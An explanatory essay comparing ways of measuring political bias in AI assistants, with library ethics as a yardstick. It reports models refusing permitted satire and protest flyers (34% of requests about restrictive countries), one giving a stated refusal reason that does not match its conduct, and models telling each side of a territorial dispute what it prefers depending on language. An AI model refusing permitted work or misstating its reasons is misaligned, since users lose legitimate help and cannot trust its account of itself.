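- Even-handedness: whether both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
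- Opposing perspectives: whether an answer acknowledges the other side, through counterarguments, caveats or words such as "although".
- Refusals: whether the model declines a request.

Anthropic tested AI models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers. On even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, which Anthropic considers about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 66%. Answers acknowledged the other side much less often, with Opus 4.1 having the highest rate at 46%. A model can score high on even-handedness and still rarely acknowledge the other side, because both persuasive essays in a pair can be equally good even if each is one-sided.

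None of the three criteria measures which side a model favours when the user has not picked one. A model could write excellent essays for both parties and still answer "the Democrats" whenever a user asked which party was right.

Requiring equally strong evidence is also a mistake for some pairs. If one user asks for research showing that immigrants commit more crime than other Americans, and another asks for research showing that they don't, an accurate assistant would have less to offer the first user, because most American studies have found that they don't. It would lose marks for that.

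Anthropic checked its grader, Claude, against other models. GPT-5 agreed with Claude on 92% of the judgments about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. This disagreement is a problem because polite evasion is one of the more likely forms of bias.

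### Faults in a single answer

OpenAI grades answers one at a time and looks for particular faults. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting her words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the slant of her question.
- Personal political expression: stating a political opinion as the model's own.
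- Asymmetric coverage: favouring one perspective where several are legitimate and the user has not asked for only one.
- Political refusals: declining a political question without a valid reason.

This list largely matches what RUSA and ALA already expect of reference librarians. User escalation is the exception, probably because librarians rarely respond to a question with more anger than the patron who asked it.

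OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt on immigration is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded". OpenAI used its own model, GPT-5 thinking, to score the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

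A score of 0.1 is hard to interpret, since even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Comparisons between the prompts are more informative. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, and they were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. It acknowledges that the rate is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be a tenth of the political ones. OpenAI also left web search out of the evaluation, so the evaluation did not test the choice of sources, where the election audits found so many partisan sites.

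### Slant as users see it

American political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public to judge the political slant of AI models. They collected answers from 24 models on 30 political topics and showed them to Americans without naming the models. Participants compared the answers in pairs and judged which way they leaned. A model's score is the average of the judgments of its answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people.

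Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing it "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people judged it left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant and trusted the answers more.

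The Democrats' judgments are the most persuasive part of this study, because Democrats had no obvious reason to complain about answers that favoured their side. The researchers also mostly chose questions about values, where public perception is a reasonable guide, though it would be a poor one on matters of fact. Hall concedes that people may see an accurate answer as slanted, and he planned to test whether they do.

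In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that AI companies should not grade their own models, because a model may miss biases it shares with the answers it grades, and the public is unlikely to trust the result anyway. He also reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from the public's.

Other research supports his doubts about models as judges, though for a somewhat different reason. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A model that grades this way would overstate left-wing bias rather than overlook it, so a company that uses its own model as the judge will not necessarily get a favourable result.

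### An answer that both sides call fair

Researchers can also survey people on whether an answer is fair to them, which is a different question from which way it leans. Stray (2025), a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, bases his definition of neutrality on this question in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, and calls his rule "maximum equal approval". Under this rule, an assistant should respond to a controversial topic with the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving.

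Suppose researchers survey supporters and opponents of rent control about two answers, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A and B have the same average approval, but B is better under Stray's rule because 60% of each side approves of it, while most opponents of rent control feel misrepresented by A.

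Stray's wording is less clear about an answer C that 90% of supporters and 70% of opponents call fair. C fails the requirement of equal percentages, but Stray also describes the rule as choosing the highest approval "that all sides can reach simultaneously", and on that description C wins because at least 70% of each group calls it fair. Choosing C seems more sensible, since it does better than B with both groups.

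The rule goes wrong on settled questions. For example, the measles vaccine does not cause autism. Suppose 95% of people who accept this call an accurate answer fair, but only 15% of those who believe in the link do. An answer claiming that scientists are still debating the matter might get 50% from each group, and this false answer would then rank higher under the rule. The assistant could honestly raise the 15% by explaining that parents suspect a link because children usually get the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism appear, but it is unlikely to reach 50% without misleading somebody.

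Stray limits the rule to controversial topics and calls it a default for when there is no "more specific knowledge", so he would presumably exempt the vaccine question. But then, before the survey starts, someone has to decide which questions are settled, and the survey can't be used to decide that.

He also considers requiring that an assistant have no effect on how people vote. A model trained to meet that requirement would try to stop people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding facts or lying. For the same reason, he doesn't treat the shift towards Biden in Yujin Potter's experiment as proof of bias. It matters whether people moved because they heard better arguments or because the chatbots left something out.

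### Different standards for different requests

Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, applies different standards to different kinds of request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts from journalism, intelligence, law and other fields agreed on a flowchart for this. A judge following it first classifies the user's request and then applies the rules for that type. The examples in the table are invented.

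| Type of request | Example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | "How many people crossed the border last year?" | Gives the facts without slanted framing |
| Directed | "Write a speech against the new border wall." | Argues the side the user asked for |
| Loaded | "Why does the government want open borders?" | Corrects the false premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | "Should we admit more refugees?" | Presents the positions in balance, without steering |
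| Open-ended | "What should I know about immigration?" | Calls the issue complicated only if the answer shows why |

Under these rules, refusing to write the speech would be a failure of neutrality, and so would treating strongly and weakly supported claims as equals. This standard therefore resolves the vaccine problem, which Stray's rule does not. But the result depends heavily on how a question is first classified, and people may disagree about whether "Why do gun laws fail?" is loaded or factual.

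Two experts separately applied the rules to about 160 answers. Their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was above the minimum of 0.67 that Forum AI had set. The experts' agreement on whether the failing answers leaned left or right was lower, at 0.65. When an AI judge that follows the experts' rules was compared with their final verdicts on neutrality, it scored 0.86 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases.

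The experts agree fairly well about whether an answer is neutral and a little less well about which way it leans. Goldfarb and colleagues admit that another panel of equally qualified people might set different standards. Goldfarb's team keeps its test questions secret so that companies can't train models to pass, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Anthropic, by contrast, has published its questions and grading instructions.

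Hall co-wrote the paper, so when he argues for independent evaluation, he is also arguing for a product he helped build. Jillian Fisher, another co-author, argued in 2025 that full political neutrality is impossible for AI. The best rating an answer can receive is "approximate neutrality", which is consistent with her view.

### Results from 2026

The most detailed company figures are Anthropic's and OpenAI's from autumn 2025, and both companies have since replaced the models they tested. Outside testers have published newer results.

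On 24 June 2026 The Washington Post published a test of six models. It sorted them by whether their answers to political questions contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) gives the full breakdown for four companies, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* identifies the models.

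| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The other two were DeepSeek V4 Pro, which gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, and Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab, which did so 50% of the time despite its maker's promise of "conservative principles". GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments once, which counted as 3%, so the Post seems to have asked about 30 questions. A single answer would then move a model's figure by about three points, which is too little to affect the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini but enough to make the difference between Claude and Grok in the left-hand column meaningless.

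The test also rewards giving both sides whether or not the question calls for it. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. A model that omits that argument is not necessarily biased towards the left, though perhaps a user should hear it. The Decoder objected that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights.

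A month earlier, Forum AI had put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. It reported in Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) that 90% of the answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". An answer failed if it had any one of these problems, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often the answers were biased. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that when answers were biased, those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and those from Grok mostly leaned right.

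The largest of the new tests comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election on 13 September 2026. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 97 policy proposals from online questionnaires that match voters with parties, and added ten of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, and worded each request three times, once calling the proposal a good idea, once calling it a bad idea and once without judging it. This produced 24,717 requests for each of six models, or 148,302 in all, of which 146,350 yielded usable text.

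An AI classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into five grades, from purely in favour (+2) through balanced (0) to purely against (−2). A model's position on a proposal is its average grade over the 77 tasks, excluding refusals. For example, when asked about a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts purely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 purely against, and refused three times. Its position was (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) ÷ 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

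When the request did not call the proposal good or bad, GPT mostly wrote balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok mostly wrote purely favourable text on 50, and DeepSeek did on 38. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, while Grok was clearly more conservative than the rest on migration, crime and gender. On requiring teachers and health workers to report undocumented migrants, Grok's position was +1.22, while the other models averaged −0.03. All six models usually complied when told to argue for or against a proposal.

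The researchers also measured how far each model was from Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, but Grok was almost as close to the conservative Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant. The press release from Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), makes this sound like a finding that the models are centrist.

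The distances are weak evidence of GPT's politics. The questionnaires coded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would score 0 throughout, so it would be at least one point from every party and nearest to the one with the fewest strong opinions. GPT's distances, which run from 1.52 to 1.78, look a lot like this. Its closeness to the Social Democrats may reflect the party's mild answers more than GPT's politics.

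### Why the results disagree

The two tests' results differ most clearly for the ChatGPT models. GPT-5.5 was the most one-sided model in the Post's test, while the model that Bruinsma and colleagues called "GPT Chat Latest" was the most balanced in theirs. These may be different versions, but both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and DeepSeek looks strongly left-wing in one and merely agreeable in the other.

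Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts. The Post asked political questions, so a model that gave only one side had to choose which. The Swedish requests already contained a proposal. Even the version meant to be neutral could ask for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and a model that followed the instruction would write in favour. The five models other than Grok leaned towards introducing a third legal gender and also towards repealing the law that makes it easier to change one's legal gender, though few Swedish voters would support both. The same models leaned towards prison sentences for children and a ban on burqas in public. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that favourable text shows agreement with a proposal as written, not a left-wing or right-wing ideology.

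The tests also used different judges. Claude graded Anthropic's test and GPT-5 graded OpenAI's, while Westwood and his colleagues relied on thousands of Americans. Bruinsma and colleagues prepared 540 texts for people to classify as a check on Gemini, but had not finished this check when they published. The grading scales differ too. An answer with five left-leaning arguments and one right-leaning one presumably counts as "both sides" in the Post's test, but the Swedish classifier would probably label a similar text "mostly".

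The political middle also varies by place. A position on health care that is ordinary in Stockholm can be far to the left in Texas. In an earlier American test that used the same method as the Swedish one, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Tests in neighbouring countries can also reach different conclusions. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when Danish researchers asked them whom to vote for. The Danes also used a candidate quiz, whereas the Swedes asked for essays and speeches, so the difference in methods could also explain the different results.

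Finally, testers often reach a model through a programming interface for software developers, as the Swedish researchers did, instead of through the app most people use. In the app, the company adds standing instructions (a system prompt) and may add web search and memories of earlier conversations. Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness, but it used them only when testing Claude and Grok, not GPT-5 or Gemini. GPT-5's 89% may therefore understate how even-handed ChatGPT was. Researchers at Princeton have instead audited people's own accounts, which gets closer to what users see.

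### Checking the shelves and watching the desk

Librarians have long used both basic approaches to testing. Harmeyer and McCluskey searched catalogues to see whether libraries held books from both sides, and the Post's test looks for arguments from both sides in much the same way. The Swedish profile of 107 proposals also resembles a survey of a library's holdings. Forum AI comes closest to checking a collection because it also grades the sources an assistant cites. Its judge sorts them into six types, such as scholarly, journalistic and commercial, and flags government-controlled outlets.

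Goldfarb and colleagues also tried judging sources without the experts' standards. They gave two AI coding agents a brief description of the task and had each write its own rubric. The agents' agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.30 for one and 0.03 for the other, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.79 for the judge that had the experts' standards. A company that wants its assistant to choose sources well should probably write down its criteria, as ALA tells libraries to do, and not rely on the model's own judgment.

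Anthropic's matched requests are closer to observing a reference desk. They resemble the emails that Shachaf and Horowitz sent to research libraries under different names, except that the two senders differ in politics. OpenAI's charged prompts are like questions from angry patrons. The surveys by Westwood and his colleagues, and those Stray proposes, are like exit surveys that ask patrons whether they were treated fairly. They have the same weakness, since a satisfied patron may still have received a wrong answer.

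A collection check can be misleading when applied to an assistant. In the Post's test, Grok gave only left-leaning arguments 40% of the time and only right-leaning ones 33% of the time. If those answers were books, the library would have a fairly balanced collection, and a patron could take home one of each. But a user who asks Grok a single question usually gets one side, because the balance appears only across many answers. Claude's answers were more lopsided overall, but a user was about twice as likely to get both sides from it.

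The published results also come almost entirely from single answers, while real users ask follow-up questions. An assistant's choice of facts in its second reply depends on what it wrote in the first. Surveys of readers can't detect when an answer omits a good argument that neither side has heard of, and none of these scores measures how people's opinions change over months of use. To measure that, researchers would have to follow users over time, and they would still face Stray's problem of distinguishing people who encountered a better argument from people who never saw the other one.

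## Adapting answers to country and language

The political center is different in Stockholm and Texas, so the makers of an assistant that serves both have to decide how far its answers should differ between them. Library collections have always varied by place, and people expect them to. Under the first article of the Library Bill of Rights, a library provides books for all the people of the community it serves. The American Library Association also asks for material in every language the community uses and for works by local producers. A library in a Minnesota town with many Somali families should therefore buy books in Somali.

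The same guidance limits how much say the community gets. Community interest is a reason to add material, but community disapproval is not a reason to take it away, since the association's rule against avoiding controversy applies here too. (How far local officials may overrule librarians on this is a matter for the courts.)

It can be hard to tell low interest from disapproval, as the studies of school catalogues showed. Interlibrary loan helps because patrons can borrow books from another town that their own library had no reason to buy.

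Price reported that the respondents to IFLA's survey wanted codes to allow for local culture "alongside global references such as IFLA's". That leaves open what a librarian should do when local culture and the global code conflict.

### Four kinds of adaptation

Suppose a user writes in Portuguese to ask whether she has to vote. An assistant can reply in Portuguese, use examples she will recognise, and give any sums in her own currency. Librarians would defend this, and it carries little risk, except that a translated term may be more loaded than the original.

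An assistant can also adapt its answer to the law and institutions of the user's country. Most adults in Brazil have to vote, but nobody in Portugal does, so if a user asks in Portuguese whether she has to vote, the correct answer depends on her citizenship, which her language doesn't reveal. A library in Lisbon stocks Portuguese election guides because the rules differ by country. An assistant that doesn't know her country should ask, or cover both countries in a sentence. Adapting to her country's law is different from guessing her politics and adjusting the answer to suit them.

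Deciding which issues count as contested in each country is more delicate. Private ownership of handguns divides Americans bitterly and hardly comes up in Japan, so a library in Ohio can reasonably buy more books about it than one in Osaka. But, as with evolution, the amount of local argument does not determine whether a question is open. A question stays open if informed people elsewhere dispute it, so a Japanese user who asks about handguns should still get the case for owning them, even if few of her neighbours would make it. An assistant can use local debate to judge which arguments people already know and which need explaining.

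Finally, an assistant could change which facts it states. A librarian could defend adding a fact because it matters locally, but not leaving one out because it is unwelcome there. For example, the fine for not voting in Brazil is only a few reais. If an assistant left this out because Brazilian officials wanted a high turnout, it would be doing what the American Library Association calls censorship.

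A short answer must leave most things out, but an assistant can judge relevance by the same standard in every country and language. It can also supply the missing material when a user asks, much as a library uses interlibrary loan to get books it doesn't hold.

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023), an early study of how language models answer questions about disputed territories, makes a similar distinction. It argues that adapting answers to a user's culture may be desirable, but less so when the user asks which country a territory belongs to.

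### Who owns Crimea?

Russia seized the Crimean peninsula from Ukraine in 2014 and annexed it. An assistant's makers could choose among three ways to handle a question about who owns it.

An assistant could give everyone the same verdict, such as "Crimea belongs to Ukraine." This matches the position of most governments, and anyone can check whether the assistant sticks to it. But the verdict leaves out that Russia controls the peninsula, which a traveller or an exporter needs to know. It also doesn't tell readers who disagree why other people hold that view.

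AI companies could also give each country the answer its government prefers, telling Russians that Crimea is Russian and Ukrainians that it is Ukrainian. No librarian could defend this, since the company would be deliberately misinforming at least one group. The company would also have trouble distinguishing the groups, because millions of Ukrainians speak Russian at home, and an assistant that went by language would tell them that Crimea is Russian.

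The remaining policy is to report who claims the territory, who controls it and who recognizes the claim, and to give everyone the same report in their own language:

> Most governments consider Crimea part of Ukraine, but Russia has controlled it since 2014. Russia bases its claim on historical ties and on a referendum it held there after its troops had taken over. The UN General Assembly called that referendum invalid by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. A few governments, including North Korea's, recognize Crimea as Russian. If you're thinking of going there, Russian officials run the border, and Ukraine treats entering from Russia as a crime.

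This is the best of the three, though many Russians would still call it biased. An assistant should answer that charge by using the same format when the controlling power is an American ally. It should report that Israel has held the Golan Heights since 1967, that most governments consider them occupied Syrian territory, and that the United States recognized Israeli sovereignty there in 2019. Stopping after the competing claims would create false balance, even when the statement is accurate, as in "Russia and Ukraine both claim Crimea."

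Diplomatic recognition can also be misleading, because governments recognize territories partly to please their allies. Only about a dozen recognize Taiwan's government, although it has run the island since 1949 and most countries trade with Taiwan much as they would with any other country. An assistant asked about Taiwan therefore has to explain what recognition means as well as who grants it.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the island's sovereignty and avoid phrases such as "province of China". An accurate account of Beijing's claim could easily contain one of those phrases, so the scores measure agreement with Taipei better than they measure accuracy.

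The comparison between languages is more useful because Ko applied the same standard to both. DeepSeek Chat met it on five of the ten questions in Chinese but only one in English, while GPT-5.2 met it on all ten in both. Ko counts 15 of the 17 models as inconsistent, but at least four had the same score in both languages. Ko also suspects that Chinese companies intentionally aim propaganda at English speakers, but ten questions aren't enough to show this.

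### Asking in each side's language

Some models have given each side of a dispute its preferred answer, though nobody chose this as a policy. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven disputes between countries with different languages. In 36.7% of cases, the models switched sides depending on the language of the question. When asked about the Aegean islands, GPT-4o-mini supported Greece in Greek and Turkey in Turkish.

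Crimea was an exception. Six of the seven models supported Ukraine's claim in English and kept to it under every method tested, including translation and opposing arguments. Models may be steadier on disputes that have been written about worldwide. Many of the questions also asked the model to choose a side, so these results show which side a model chooses when pressed. A model might do better if it could describe the dispute instead.

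Newer models no longer flip on Ukraine, but they still lean by different amounts. In Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with twenty statements about the war in 112 languages. Ten statements took Russia's side and ten took Ukraine's. The measure is a simple subtraction:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones

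A model that agreed fully with every Ukrainian statement and with no Russian one would score −100. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, scoring −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

Chupilkin then matched languages to countries. Countries whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to their economies (a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match) and to view Russia less favourably (0.57). He suggests that wartime propaganda entered the training data, but he did not trace any propaganda to that data.

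Part of the pattern may come from models understanding some languages poorly. A model that understands Sango poorly would give muddled ratings, which push the balance towards zero, and in this study that looks like sympathy for Russia. This can't explain the gap between Russian and Ukrainian, since models handle both well. Some of the statements are also matters of opinion, such as whether sanctions are justified, and a strong lean on those is unbalanced in any language.

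### Who invented the radio?

Language also affects which facts an answer includes. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while most other people credit Guglielmo Marconi. The models named Popov in 85% of their answers in Russian and in about half of their answers in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, who printed with movable type in China four centuries before Gutenberg, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese. They named Alberto Santos-Dumont, Brazil's aviation pioneer, 15 points more often in Portuguese.

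Answers in a claimant's own language were slightly shorter on average, so longer answers don't explain the gains. The gains were larger for countries that honour an inventor with holidays, banknotes and museums.

This partly resembles what a good library does. Russian users got more about Popov without losing Marconi, whom the models named almost every time in every language. Only 4.6% of all answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor. But the models fail the people who would learn most from seeing Popov's name. Russians have probably heard of him at school, while answers to other users leave him out about half the time.

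Answers about more painful parts of history can also vary by language. In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025), models gave nearly the same answers in every language about the Holocaust in Romania. But on the population of Transylvania, which Hungary and Romania have long disputed, answers in Hungarian differed sharply from the rest. Whether a claim about population is true doesn't depend on the language, so a company can't call this kind of difference local relevance.

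### One country, four languages

Researchers can't easily separate the effects of language and country, because a question in Swedish usually comes from Sweden. Switzerland makes this easier because its voters decide the same national ballots in German, French, Italian and Romansh. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, but it refused so many of the Romansh questions that the second figure is based on about 28 answers.

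A library in Geneva may own more books in French than one in Zurich, but it has no reason to recommend a different vote. The results also show that inconsistency can be avoided, at least in major languages and on yes-or-no questions.

Open-ended writing is harder to keep consistent across languages. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had eleven models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote passages in favour, passages against and passages meant to be neutral. The researchers measured where the neutral passages fell between the model's own two extremes. They could therefore detect a model drifting towards one side on gender in Korean and towards the other in Greek without having to decide what the correct midpoint was.

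Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the systematic differences, and the choice of model for only 12%. Switching from one company's assistant to another would therefore move the midpoint less than switching languages. But systematic differences made up only 12% of all the variation. The other 88% came from how the researchers worded individual requests, so two people asking in the same language can get answers that differ more than if they had asked in different languages. All the models received the same translated phrases, so the effect of a poor translation could be mistaken for an effect of the language.

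There is little basis for calling this drift cultural adaptation. Amayuelas and colleagues checked whether it followed the known values of the cultures concerned and found no match beyond chance. No language was more conservative than the others on every topic. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested 14 languages on a political compass, a chart with one economic and one social axis, and likewise treats shifts between languages as a fact about measurement rather than proof that models reason in culturally adapted ways. A librarian who buys Somali books has looked at who lives in her town, whereas a model's neutral point moved in Greek without anyone making a similar check.

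### What models read in each language

Training data is the most likely source of many of these differences. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) measured the share of state media in two large web collections of the kind developers use for training. It counted independent public broadcasters as state media, along with government-controlled outlets. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have much more text from other sources. A speaker of a small language may therefore get answers that depend heavily on one government's journalists.

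English has a related problem. Government-controlled outlets produced about 40% of the English state-media pages that a web crawl collected between 2013 and 2016, and 93% by mid-2025. The last jump came mainly because independent outlets had begun to block the crawlers. They had good commercial reasons to do so, but the effect is similar to a library dropping independent news sources such as the BBC while keeping every free newspaper that embassies send it.

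One remedy is to have the assistant read outlets from each side before it answers. The researchers tested this with questions about 251 disputed territories. On Crimea, for example, Russian state media wrote that the peninsula "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia "annexed" it. When the models used articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages than when they used only outlets from the country associated with the question's language. But the answers also agreed less with Wikipedia, which the researchers used as the standard of accuracy.

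The four models, which included GPT-4o, were old, and Wikipedia is an imperfect standard. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) found in *The Rashomon Wikipedia* that Wikipedia's language editions give divergent accounts of contested events, and that the Russian account of the Soviet occupation of Bessarabia in 1940 shifted significantly in 2024. Still, the result should worry anyone who thinks that balance means one source from each side, because a librarian who bought one book from each government's press would meet that standard with nothing but propaganda.

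### A foreign law in an Australian answer

Adaptation is hardest to defend when an assistant applies one country's restrictions to people in another. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, tested for this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of the places enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

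The models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five requests about Xi Jinping, and in one refusal it claimed not to criticize any political leader in a protest context. Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the king of Thailand because of the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make insulting the monarchy a crime.

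The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where no such law applied. A Melbourne library would look absurd if it removed *The King Never Smiles*, a critical biography of Thailand's late king, because Thailand had banned it.

When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so their refusals don't show that they are biased toward autocrats. They were also less likely to recommend joining protests against the restrictive governments, but often because of the danger to protesters. That danger is worth mentioning to someone in Riyadh, but it is a poor reason to refuse to write a limerick for someone in Sydney.

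The board did not test whether a user's own location or language affects the answers, and it could not determine why the models refused. It warns that a model's stated reason is not reliable evidence of the real one. Gemini's reference to Thai law may reflect a rule, a habit learned from cautious text, or neither.

### What OpenAI has promised

Companies can at least commit in advance to what local versions may change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users and developers can override. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) applies this distinction to localization. Local versions may change an answer's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to omit something, the company will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why, and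 will also identify anything it adds.

This is close to the line a librarian would draw. It allows the first two kinds of adaptation, as in OpenAI's pilot for Estonian students, which uses the local curriculum. It rules out the fourth unless the law requires it. OpenAI is less explicit about which questions count as contested in a given country, though "balance" presumably covers some of that.

The promise covers only products like ChatGPT that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. On the day OpenAI published it, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that the company was working on a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The details were not final, and the public there would keep the global ChatGPT.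 OpenAI's rules against manipulation and eroding participation in civic life apply to every version, but a company could probably produce a chatbot that flatters a monarchy without clearly breaking either rule.

OpenAI's promise also covers only deliberate changes. No rule removed Popov from answers in English, so users will get no notice that he is missing. To keep the balance of facts the same everywhere, a company would have to restrain its localization team, and also ask its assistant the same questions in many languages and correct the differences.

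The Oversight Board considers it unclear how AI companies handle conflicts between local law and human rights. Social media companies have had to deal with these conflicts for two decades. Some publish the number of government requests they receive, and they increasingly block a post only in the country whose law forbids it. An AI company could also publish the number of requests it receives, and withhold an answer only in the country whose law forbids it.

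### When the law requires silence

If a user in a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality asks about gay rights, ChatGPT might reply that the request violates that country's law, according to Albergotti. This is much better than a vague refusal or an answer with a hidden gap. The user learns that the information exists and who is keeping it from her, so she can look for it elsewhere if she has access to other sources.

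A notice isn't always enough, though. A gay man who asks whether the police could arrest him for living with his partner needs to know the law and how the police enforce it. OpenAI has promised easy access to safety-critical information, and replying with only a notice would break that promise.

A notice also does little to balance a debate in which only one side is legal. If a user asks whether her country should keep its monarchy and the law forbids arguing for a republic, an assistant could give the case for the monarchy and add that it has left something out. She would still have read only arguments for the monarchy. The assistant would do better to decline to argue either side and explain why, while still answering factual questions about how the monarchy works.

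A government official may telephone a company instead of using a law. The Oversight Board wants notices to cover such informal pressure as well as legal restrictions, and to name the country responsible. OpenAI's promise mentions only legal requirements, so a company could keep a promise worded that way without telling users about informal pressure.

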